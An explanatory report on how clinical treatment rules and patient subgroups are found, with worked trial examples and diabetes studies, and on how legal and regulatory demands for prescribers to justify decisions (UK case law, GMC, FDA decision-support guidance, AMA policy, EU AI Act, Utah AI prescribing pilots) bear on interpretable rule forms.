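# Interpretability requirements for clinical treatment rules and their effect on the search for patient subgroups

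## Treatment rules, subgroups and how they are found

A treatment rule assigns a treatment to each patient according to recorded characteristics such as age, weight or kidney function. Statisticians also call it a treatment regime or a policy. Such rules are most useful to a prescriber choosing between two drugs that work equally well on average, because each drug can still work better than the other for some patients. Prescribers face this choice daily in type 2 diabetes. *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy* (Shields, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) states that guidelines leave most patients with type 2 diabetes a broad choice of drugs and distinguish the drugs mainly by cost and side effects.

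In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to drug A and 1,000 to drug B. Half the patients on each drug are under 60. Among these younger patients, 350 of 500 respond to A (70%) and 250 of 500 to B (50%). The order reverses among patients aged 60 or over, with 200 of 500 responding to A (40%) and 300 of 500 to B (60%). In total, 550 of the 1,000 patients on each drug respond (55%), so the overall result shows no difference between the drugs.

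The patients under 60 are a subgroup, a set of patients defined by stated characteristics. In this subgroup, A beats B by 20 percentage points, while among the older patients B beats A by 20. Each figure is a conditional treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between two treatments among patients with the same recorded characteristics. These effects give the treatment rule "A if under 60, otherwise B". The value of a rule is the average outcome if every patient received the treatment it assigns. Here that is half of 70% plus half of 60%, or 65%, compared with 55% if everyone received A or everyone received B. The gain is 10 points rather than 20 because half the patients would have received the better drug for their age group anyway.

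Let x stand for a patient's recorded characteristics, τ(x) for the conditional effect of A over B, and d(x) for the treatment that the rule assigns. The best rule gives A wherever τ(x) is positive and B wherever it is negative. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects versus building individualized treatment rules* (2022) adds that the error in the estimated outcomes limits how much value a rule built from them can lose. The loss can be far below that limit, because only the sign of τ(x) determines which treatment is best. An analyst who estimated the younger patients' benefit from A at 5 points instead of 20 would still give them the right drug.

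Real rules can be just as short. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2015) quotes one that Gail and Simon proposed in 1985 from a breast cancer trial. The rule assigns chemotherapy alone to patients aged 50 or under whose progesterone receptor level is 10 or less, and chemotherapy with tamoxifen to everyone else.

Shields and colleagues found a reversal like the one in the invented trial when they ran the TriMaster trial. They randomised 525 people with type 2 diabetes to take three drugs in varying order, 16 weeks on each, and measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the preceding weeks (lower is better). Average HbA1c was similar on the three drugs, at 59.6, 60.0 and 60.6 mmol/mol. But patients with a body mass index (BMI) above 30 averaged 1.44 mmol/mol lower on pioglitazone than on sitagliptin,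 while patients with a BMI of 30 or below averaged 1.48 lower on sitagliptin. A patient who takes the better drug for their group instead of the other therefore gains about 1.5 mmol/mol. Shields and colleagues put the benefit at about 3, but that is the difference between the two groups' effects, like the 40 points between +20 and −20 in the invented trial.

The value of a rule also depends on which outcome the researchers average, so the best rule for glucose may not be the best for weight or for patients' preferences. In TriMaster, patients weighed more on pioglitazone than on sitagliptin, and the gap was widest among the heavier patients, whose glucose pioglitazone lowered more than sitagliptin did. Patients' own ranking of the two drugs did not differ reliably between the BMI groups.

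### Prognostic and predictive features

Suppose also that half the patients in each age group of the invented trial smoke, and that smoking lowers the response rate by 20 percentage points whichever drug they take.

| Patients | Respond to A | Respond to B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, non-smokers | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Under 60, smokers | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| 60 or over, non-smokers | 50% | 70% | −20 |
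| 60 or over, smokers | 30% | 50% | −20 |

Smoking is a prognostic feature because it changes the expected outcome whichever treatment the patient takes. It has no bearing on the choice of drug, so a rule that gave A to smokers and B to non-smokers would have a value of 55%, no better than ignoring smoking. Age is a predictive feature because it changes how much better one treatment is than the other.

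Prognostic and predictive features are easy to confuse when looking at one drug alone. Among patients on A, 65% of non-smokers and 45% of smokers respond, and the same 20-point gap appears among patients on B. A doctor who saw only the results for A might wrongly conclude that it suits non-smokers. *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers* (2016), by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, a joint body of the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, warns that studies of patients on a single therapy generally cannot separate the two kinds of feature. It also describes the opposite mistake. A marker can look useless because patients with and without it do equally well on a new drug, even though patients with the marker do worse on the standard drug and are therefore the ones who benefit from the new one.

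Doctors have confused prognostic features with predictive ones. *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* quotes a finding that sex and tumour histology, which doctors routinely used to choose treatment for non-small cell lung cancer, are prognostic but not predictive. However, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Predictive Biomarker* (2016) lists squamous histology as a reason to avoid the drug pemetrexed in favour of other standard chemotherapies. Both can be right, because a feature is predictive only for a particular pair of treatments. The Working Group therefore asks that evidence for a predictive marker specify the alternative treatments.

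A group of patients can also be medically distinct without needing a different drug. *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026) reviews a well-known division of diabetes into subtypes, found by grouping patients with similar clinical features. The subtypes differ in their risk of kidney and eye disease. But when a trial compared two drug classes in two of the severe subtypes, the same class lowered HbA1c more in both, by 8.6 and 7.8 mmol/mol. The trial's entry criteria left the two groups less distinct than usual, so the result may not hold for every patient with those subtypes.

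Even a predictive feature may leave the prescription unchanged. If A beat B by 30 points in younger patients and by 10 in older ones, age would be predictive, but everyone should still get A unless side effects or cost outweighed the smaller benefit. Statisticians call this a quantitative interaction, and they call a reversal like the one in the invented trial a qualitative interaction. Whether a feature counts as predictive also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* defines prognostic features as those that leave a relative measure of effect, such as a hazard ratio, unchanged. If smoking had halved every response rate in the invented trial, the ratio of A to B among the young would have stayed at 1.4 and the difference would have shrunk from 20 points to 10, but A would still have been the better drug for them.

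### The effect that nobody observes

All these effects are averages over groups. For one patient, the effect of A over B is the difference between two potential outcomes, the one that would occur on A and the one that would occur on B. The patient takes only one drug, so the other outcome never occurs. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years on the standard treatment and one year after a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors never learn how long she would have lived after the operation.

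It limits what a prescriber can claim for a rule. In the invented trial, 70% of younger patients respond to A and 50% to B. These percentages would appear if 20% responded only to A, 50% to either drug and nobody only to B. They would also appear if 50% responded only to A, 20% to either drug and 30% only to B. Nobody could tell from the trial which case is true. In the second case, the rule would still be the best available, but it would give 30% of younger patients the wrong drug.

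Letting each patient try every drug, as in TriMaster, comes closer to showing how much individuals differ in their response. But one period on each drug is not enough to separate the drug's effect from ordinary fluctuation in the patient. Mori and colleagues therefore recommend repeated crossover trials, in which each person takes at least one of the treatments twice. They know of no such trials for glucose-lowering drugs and only one successful example for blood pressure.

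Group averages can be estimated because chance alone decides who takes A in a randomised trial. Apart from chance differences, the patients on A and B are therefore alike in age, smoking and everything else, including things nobody recorded, so the responses on B can be used to estimate how the patients on A would have responded to B. Randomisation also lets researchers estimate the value of a rule that no doctor has followed. In the invented trial, 1,000 of the 2,000 patients happened to receive the drug that the age rule would have given them, with 500 younger patients on A and 500 older ones on B. Of these 1,000, 650 responded, which gives the 65%.

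In ordinary medical records, doctors chose each patient's drug. Suppose they gave A to 90% of younger smokers and to only 10% of younger non-smokers. The younger patients on A would then be mostly smokers. Among all younger patients, 62% of those on A would respond and 58% of those on B, so a true benefit of 20 percentage points would look like 4. An analyst can correct this error by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, but only if the records include smoking.

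Observational data therefore need an assumption of no unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of drug had nothing to do with how they would have fared on either. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds automatically in a randomised study and that nobody can test it in an observational one. Their second requirement, positivity, is that every treatment was possible for every kind of patient. Its role is clearest in the way they estimate a rule's value. They count the patients who happened to receive what the rule assigns and weight each by the inverse of the chance of receiving it, so that a patient with a one-in-ten chance counts for ten. Where the chance is zero, there is no patient to count. (They combine the weights with a model of outcomes, and with enough data the estimate is sound if either part is correct.)

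Even a randomised trial relies on some assumptions. Each patient's recorded outcome must be the outcome of the treatment as defined. Wang and Tom (2026) add in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, a condition that vaccination can violate.

Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, show how much can depend on these assumptions. They used 100,107 drug starts in English general practice to build a model that predicts a patient's HbA1c on each of five classes of diabetes drug. They treated nine features, including age, sex and BMI, as predictive. They included smoking, ethnicity and deprivation as prognostic features, partly to correct for differences between the patients who received each class. Because nobody could observe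 a patient's outcome on the drugs not taken, they tested the model on matched pairs in which one patient had started the class the model ranked best and a similar patient had started another. Across 12,373 pairs from regions held back for this test, HbA1c was 5.3 mmol/mol lower in the patients who had started the top-ranked class, the same difference the model had predicted.

Matching balances only the variables in the records, so the randomised comparisons are stronger evidence. In the TriMaster data, the model predicted an average benefit of 2.3 mmol/mol and the observed benefit was 1.9. This is good agreement for the three drug classes tested there, and two further trials added a fourth. None of the trials included GLP-1 receptor agonists, which the model ranked first in a third of cases, more often than any other class. For those drugs, the ranking still depends on there being no unmeasured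 confounding.

### Two routes to a rule

Researchers can name a few subgroups in advance and test them, or let an algorithm search for them. *Modern approaches for evaluating treatment effect heterogeneity* (Lipkovich, Svensson and colleagues, 2023) associates the first approach with regulatory guidance, which typically has trial sponsors examine a few groups defined by basic demographic or clinical features.

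TriMaster took this route, testing two hypotheses that Shields and colleagues wrote down before the trial, one about BMI and one about kidney function. Earlier records and trials had pointed to both. The kidney hypothesis also had a mechanism, because canagliflozin stops the kidney from reabsorbing glucose and so should have less effect in patients whose kidneys filter less. Patients with mildly reduced kidney function did better on sitagliptin than on canagliflozin, by 1.74 mmol/mol. Patients with normal function did better on canagliflozin by 1.08 mmol/mol, though the confidence interval included zero. A prescriber who relies on such a result can name the group, the reason for expecting a difference and the trial that tested it. But researchers who test only the subgroups they thought of will miss any others.

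An algorithm can examine far more subgroups. With 20 features and nine possible cut-offs for each, there are 180 ways to divide the patients in two and more than 60,000 subgroups that combine a condition on one feature with a condition on another. A search may find a group that no clinician would have proposed, but with so many comparisons, some will look impressive by chance.

A search does not always produce a subgroup that people can describe. Lipkovich and colleagues describe two ways to use estimates of conditional effects. One is to select all patients whose estimated benefit exceeds some threshold, however complicated the formula behind the estimate. The other is to summarise the estimates in a small decision tree, which yields groups such as "under 60 with normal kidney function", but some patients in a favourable group may individually have no expected benefit. The five-drug model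 lies between testing and searching, because Dennis and colleagues fixed its nine predictive features beforehand and then used the data to determine how each one shifts the comparison between drugs.

Tools that compute a recommendation from many inputs have already reached the clinic. The University of Oxford (2026) reported a randomised trial, in more than 500 adults with depression, of an AI tool that helps doctors and patients choose an antidepressant. However the recommendation was reached, a person signs the prescription, and a patient, a colleague or a court may ask that person to explain it. How does requiring prescribers to be able to defend a recommendation affect the search for subgroups and patients' outcomes?

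## Who can ask a prescriber for reasons, and what counts as an answer

A doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, even when someone else suggested the drug. MDDUS, a UK organisation that defends doctors against complaints and claims, advises in *Prescribing* that a GP who prescribes on a specialist's recommendation must still be able to explain why the drug was appropriate. The explanation can include what the specialist said. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and disciplines UK doctors, treats software in much the same way. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* says that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take with AI, and that whoever built, tested or updated the tool remains responsible for that work.

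Patients, colleagues, regulators, insurers and courts can all ask a prescriber for reasons, but they need them for different purposes, so an answer that satisfies one can be useless to another. For example, a patient has to choose between treatments, while an insurer has to decide whether to pay.

### Patients

The GMC's *Deciding if it is safe to propose, prescribe or provide medicines, treatment* says doctors should agree the treatment with the patient and explain its likely benefits, its risks and side effects, how long it will probably last and any arrangements for monitoring. When doctors use AI, the GMC also expects them to discuss the technology, the other options and any uncertainties and limitations.

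The legal duty to inform patients comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery has diabetes, and women with diabetes run a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not warn her, and after complications her son was born with serious disabilities. The court ruled in her favour, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

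That left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The court settled this in a prescribing case, *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died of a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital. His cardiologist had not offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. Some doctors would have prescribed one, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her view. The court rejected his family's argument that judges should decide whether the drug was a reasonable alternative, and left that question to professional judgement.

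They gave the example of a doctor who identifies ten possible treatments but considers only four reasonable. A responsible body of opinion supports ruling out the other six. The doctor need not mention those six, but must tell the patient about all four reasonable treatments, with the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of each, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable.

A treatment rule does not provide all of this. In the invented trial, the rule "A if under 60, otherwise B" assigns drug B to a patient of 62. If both drugs are reasonable options, her doctor should be able to tell her that about 60% of patients her age respond to B and 40% to A, and how the side effects compare. The rule contains none of these figures. A flexible model that predicts her chance of responding to each drug would supply the response rates, even if nobody could follow its calculations.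 The readable rule is more helpful if she asks why she should take B when her younger sister takes A, because the doctor can point to her age.

### Colleagues and professional regulators

Colleagues usually learn a prescriber's reasons from the patient's notes. The GMC's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* lists what records should usually include, such as the relevant clinical findings, the drugs prescribed, the information shared with the patient and the decisions made. Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from an organisation that defends doctors, adds the role AI played and the clinician's own reasoning.

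A readable rule makes it easy for a doctor to record the reason for a treatment and for others to check it. If the notes show that a doctor chose canagliflozin because the patient's kidney function was normal, the next doctor will know to reconsider the drug if kidney function declines. When the only recorded reason is that a model ranked the drug first, the next doctor can't tell from the notes which changes in the patient should prompt a review. That doctor would have to run the model again, and would need to know which version and inputs the first doctor used.

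A regulator asks whether the doctor prescribed responsibly. The GMC requires doctors to know enough about the patient's health, to be satisfied that the drug will meet the patient's needs and to base treatment on the best available evidence. An earlier version of its guidance, *Good Practice in prescribing and managing medicines and devices* (2022), said that doctors "must be prepared to explain and justify" their decisions. In the current version, the GMC instead assures doctors that they will be able to do so if they apply the standards with professional judgement, in good faith and in patients' interests. It also accepts that not every departure from the standards is serious.

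Neither version restricts the kind of rule a doctor may follow. More specific requirements may come. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a page from the RCGP, the UK's professional body for GPs, notes that general practice has no national AI guidance of its own and that a UK regulatory framework for AI in healthcare is due in 2026.

### Payers

Many US health plans require prior authorisation for some drugs, which means the prescriber must show that the patient meets the plan's written criteria before the plan pays. The criteria may include a particular diagnosis or the failure of a cheaper drug. They are readable rules that a prescriber can satisfy with a few facts from the patient's record. A model's prediction that the patient would do better on the expensive drug helps only if the criteria allow for it.

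NHS England's policy on individual funding requests comes closer to the reasoning behind a treatment rule. A doctor who requests funding for a treatment that the service does not routinely provide must show that the patient differs significantly from others with the same condition at the same stage, and is likely to benefit significantly more than they would. The doctor therefore has to identify a predictive feature. A high predicted benefit without a stated difference would meet only one of the two requirements.

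Prescribers also demand reasons from payers. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that health plans increasingly use AI to deny, reduce or end coverage. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, resolved to seek laws requiring plans to disclose the clinical logic, evidence and version history of any tool used in a refusal. The AMA was less specific about the tools that doctors use themselves, asking for enough information to make sound clinical decisions, which "depending on the tool" might include the grading and sources of the evidence.

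### Courts

A patient who is harmed may sue over the choice of drug itself. English courts judge that choice by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures when his doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about using relaxants, and the jury found for the hospital. As the UK Supreme Court restated the test in McCulloch's case, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Scottish courts apply an equivalent test.

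In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added the qualification that a court may reject the experts' opinion if it cannot withstand logical analysis. Lord Browne-Wilkinson stressed that this should be rare, because judges cannot normally assess medical risks and benefits without expert help. When McCulloch's case reached the UK Supreme Court, the GMC's barrister argued that a doctor's view of the reasonable options must be rational and that "a doctor has to show her workings". This argument did not become part of the legal test.

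These tests favour familiar subgroups. A doctor who chooses a diabetes drug by kidney function can easily find colleagues who would do the same. If an algorithm discovers a subgroup that no clinician would have proposed, the first doctors to act on it may have no body of opinion to support them, even if the rule is good. Publication, trials and guidelines can create that support for a flexible model as well as for a readable rule. An expert defending the model could rely on its results in new patients, although people disagree about whether a doctor can be justified in following a rule without understanding it.

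In the United States, malpractice is mainly a matter of state law. Doctors must generally provide the care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would provide in similar circumstances, and expert witnesses usually tell the jury what that is. Customary practice carries great weight but does not always protect the doctor. In *Helling v Carey* (1974), a patient who had lost much of her sight to glaucoma sued her ophthalmologists. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test people under 40 for the disease because it is rare at that age. The Supreme Court of Washington still found her doctors negligent, because the test was simple and harmless. The age rule was easy to understand, and the doctors could show that their colleagues followed it, but the court rejected it on its merits.

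Few courts have gone so far. But in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, approved a standard based on competent care, under which a jury may find a customary practice inadequate. The states are divided on what doctors must tell patients. Some require them to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and others what a reasonable patient would want to know, which is close to the UK position.

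### Software that a clinician can review

US device law deals with the basis of a recommendation more directly. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

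1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information about the patient, such as symptoms and laboratory results, or with other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
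4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is meant for;
- the inputs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need;
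- the general method, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning;
- the data, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they represent the clinician's own patients and whether the developer used separate data for validation;
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance is untested or varies widely;
- for each patient, the relevant facts and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

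This criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but they need not be able to read the rule line by line. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods a developer might summarise, and it wants the basis explained in plain language however complex the software is. Developers may also meet the criterion in other ways.

Two of the FDA's examples show how disclosure can affect whether a program counts as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank authorised treatments by the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and is exempt. Its developer explains how it selected the studies, provides the full reports, summarises the strength of each study, states the basis of the ranking and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The other ranks treatments for depression and counts as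 a device. Its users cannot see the full reports and are not told which studies match the patient or what warnings apply to the drugs.

But general information about a model may not be enough. In another example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device, partly because clinicians cannot tell which variables most influenced a recommendation. A developer seeking the exemption for a flexible model would therefore be wise to provide some explanation of each recommendation, in addition to reporting the model's overall accuracy.

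The exemption can also affect which features a search uses. The FDA expects the relevance of patient information to be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature and clinical guidelines. For example, it says it would keep overseeing software that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test if the software also used genetic variants of no established relevance. So a developer whose search finds a new predictive feature may have to choose between leaving it out and losing the exemption, even if the resulting rule is only one line long.

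Software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA adds that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, a tendency called automation bias, and do so more when they have to act quickly. For example, a program that applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke, to indicate whether to start a particular drug, would be a device even if the algorithm is simple enough to work out by hand. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls the FDA's position controversial. Doctors constantly make urgent decisions, and the only evidence the FDA cites for automation bias is a 2004 article published by an aerospace institute.

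The FDA has become more lenient about software that recommends a single treatment. It normally regards a specific treatment instruction as directing the clinician's judgement, which fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The policy would not cover the program if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. Cooley says single-recommendation software can now fall outside the definition of a device, but the FDA describes only an enforcement policy, which an agency can change more easily than Congress can change a statute.

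Cooley also lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment as a regulated device. That would cover most treatment rules, but the FDA's examples do not support so broad a reading. One example is a program that meets the first three criteria and identifies which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to help a patient most.

Software that fails a criterion is a device, and its developer must meet the FDA's device requirements, which can include obtaining clearance or approval before selling it. In effect, US law lets the FDA's review take the place of the clinician's, because a developer can still sell a treatment rule that clinicians cannot review by satisfying the FDA that the rule is safe and effective.

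### Who decides whether a tool is explainable

In June 2025, AMA delegates adopted a policy that clinical AI should normally be explainable and come with data on safety and efficacy (Robeznieks, 2025, *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*). Exceptions to explainability should be rare and justified, and even then the developer must supply the data. Under the policy, an explanation of how a tool arrived at its output counts only if a qualified person can interpret it and act on it.

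The delegates wanted independent third parties, such as regulators or specialist medical societies, to decide whether a tool is explainable, because they did not trust developers to judge this themselves. They also said that explainability is no substitute for other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials, and that a developer's intellectual property should not outweigh the need for an explanation.

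The AMA based the policy on a report by its science council, which argued that unexplained recommendations remove the clinician's training and expertise from the decision. Doctors may feel compelled to act on information without knowing where it came from or being able to judge its accuracy. This argument is about the doctor's role, and it takes experiments to find out whether explanations help doctors catch a tool's mistakes.

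The AMA's policy is stricter than the FDA's guidance in one respect, because it calls for an explanation of how the tool reached its output for nearly all clinical AI, including tools that a regulator has approved. But the policy has no legal force, and its provision for exceptions could allow an unexplained model with strong trial results.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate provisions on transparency, human oversight and explanation. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering accuracy, limitations and known risks. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26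 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. EU legislators postponed them in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Software that informs treatment decisions generally belongs to the second group, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess most of it.

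Patients may gain less from the Act than doctors. Article 86 entitles people to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, but only if Annex III lists the system. The list includes emergency triage systems and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. It does not cover software merely because it is a medical device. A patient could therefore demand an explanation when a public authority used AI to find them ineligible for care, but could not use Article 86 to ask why a tool had recommended one drug over another.

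The duties on medical software may also change before they take effect. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, points out that the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices after the July amendments. But according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the European Commission has proposed revising device law so that the high-risk requirements would apply to these devices only if the Commission specifically extended them. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

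Data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

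For a treatment rule, an explanation of this kind might be "with a BMI below 30, the recommendation would have been sitagliptin". A person can read this directly from a readable rule, and a computer can obtain it from a flexible model by changing one input and rerunning the model. But the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which normally excludes decisions a doctor makes after weighing a recommendation. In *SCHUFA* (2023), an earlier case about credit scores, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision because lenders drew so strongly on it. A recommendation that doctors sign as a matter of routine could count as one for the same reason.

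### Prescriptions without a prescriber

In Utah, AI can prescribe some drugs without a doctor deciding each case. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026) describes two state-approved pilots. One company's AI renews nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from another company, Nolla Health, has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments.

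Who can give reasons for a prescription changes as the acne pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription and can explain it as any prescriber would. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards and can say whether they were sound, but did not make them. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample, so most patients will receive a prescription that no doctor has considered. The company can explain how the system works and why those treatments are on the list. The system may be able to generate an explanation of an individual choice, but it would not come from someone who had examined the patient and answers to a licensing board.

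Renewals are a partial exception, because a doctor once had reasons for starting the drug. But renewing it also involves judging that the drug still suits the patient, and the original prescriber did not make that judgement.

The FDA's exemption does not cover software of this kind, because it applies only to tools that inform a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Henry reports that in June 2026 the AMA's delegates called for laws that would allow autonomous prescribing tools to work only at the direction of the treating physician and would set rules on liability and documentation. The delegates also asked the AMA to study how such systems might be regulated and licensed. The proposed laws would give patients a doctor to ask, but a doctor who directs a system without seeing each case could explain only why it was reasonable to use the system.

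## What makes a treatment rule interpretable

Researchers do not agree on what "interpretable" means. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, found that some papers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, while a larger number distinguish them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the word covers several separate ideas, so anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which one they mean. For a treatment rule, at least five properties are involved:

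1. Hand use: a clinician can apply the rule to a patient without a computer.
2. Foreseeability: the clinician can predict how the recommendation will change if a fact about the patient changes.
3. Physiological fit: the rule's conditions agree with what doctors know about the disease and the drugs.
4. Explanation after the fact: a second method can account for a single recommendation.
5. Disclosure: the developers have published how they made the rule, including the data and the search procedure.

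The people who ask a prescriber for reasons need different properties from a treatment rule. A rule that can be applied by hand suits payers, who check a few facts against written criteria. The next doctor to see the patient needs to be able to foresee what the rule will recommend, so as to know when to review the drug. A rule that fits physiology helps an expert witness persuade a court that the choice of drug withstands logical analysis. A patient who asks "why this drug for me?" may be satisfied with an explanation after the fact. Disclosure matters most to regulators such as the FDA.

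### Six forms of rule

Treatment rules usually take one of six forms:

- An if-then list is a series of conditions that the doctor reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits the patient.
- A decision tree starts with one question, and each answer leads to another question or to a recommendation.
- A rule set joins conditions with AND and alternatives with OR, as in "A if the patient is under 60 AND has normal kidney function, OR has a BMI above 30".
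- A point score gives each feature a whole number of points and recommends treatment when the total reaches a threshold.
- A linear formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, as in "A if 12 − 0.2 × age + 0.1 × (BMI − 30) is above zero".
- A flexible model combines many terms or interactions and needs a computer, like the five-drug diabetes model with its nine predictive features.

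The forms overlap. Without the BMI term, the linear formula above is "A if under 60" written as arithmetic. Each path through a decision tree is also a rule, so a tree has as many rules as it has endpoints, or leaves (Valente, Henriques and colleagues, 2021, *Improving the compromise between accuracy, interpretability and personalization of rule-based machine learning*).

| Form | Hand use | Foreseeability | Physiological fit | Explanation of one recommendation |
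|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then list | Yes, if short | Good, but depends on the order of the lines | Open to checking line by line | The line that applied |
| Decision tree | Yes, if shallow | Good in a small tree, poor in a deep one | Open to checking path by path | The patient's path |
| Rule set | Yes, if small | Good, unless the patient meets several alternatives | Open to checking one alternative at a time | The alternative that the patient meets |
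| Point score | Yes | Very good, because each item adds a fixed amount | Open to checking item by item | The items that scored |
| Linear formula | Only with few features | Direction is clear, size takes arithmetic | Open to checking, but weights depend on the other features | Each feature's contribution |
| Flexible model | No | Only by rerunning the model | Only by testing its output | Needs a second method |

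A treatment rule's form does not determine how much its developer discloses. A developer can publish the code and data behind a flexible model, or market a one-line rule without revealing how many other rules they tried.

An if-then list is easy to use but can be harder to interpret than it looks, because each line applies only to patients who fit none of the lines above it. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents a list built from the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. The algorithm chose from 4,148 factors and produced seven lines that predict the risk of a stroke within a year. The third line gives a risk of 23.8% for patients who have had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, whether they are 50 or 85, but only if they fit neither of the first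 two lines. The sixth gives 4.6% for patients aged 70 or under, but only if they fit none of the first five.

A linear formula lets one feature offset another. In the example above, a patient aged 62 with a BMI of 36 gets 12 − 12.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so the recommendation is A. Two BMI units offset one year of age. A doctor can read this trade-off from the weights, but the weights may change when the developer adds or removes a feature. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower flu risk depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

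A treatment rule can be hard to interpret even when each of its parts is easy to read. In *A New Causal Rule Learning Approach to Interpretable Estimation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) look for subgroups defined by conditions joined with AND, and let a patient belong to several at once. They estimate the patient's treatment effect as a weighted sum of those subgroups' effects. If three subgroups have effects of 20, 15 and −7 and weights of 1/3, 1/5 and 1/10, the estimate is about 9. A doctor can read each subgroup's rule, but would need all the rules and weights to predict a recommendation. Wu and colleagues also shorten the list of rules for readers but still calculate the estimate from the longer list, so a doctor who read the short list would know only part of what determines the estimate.

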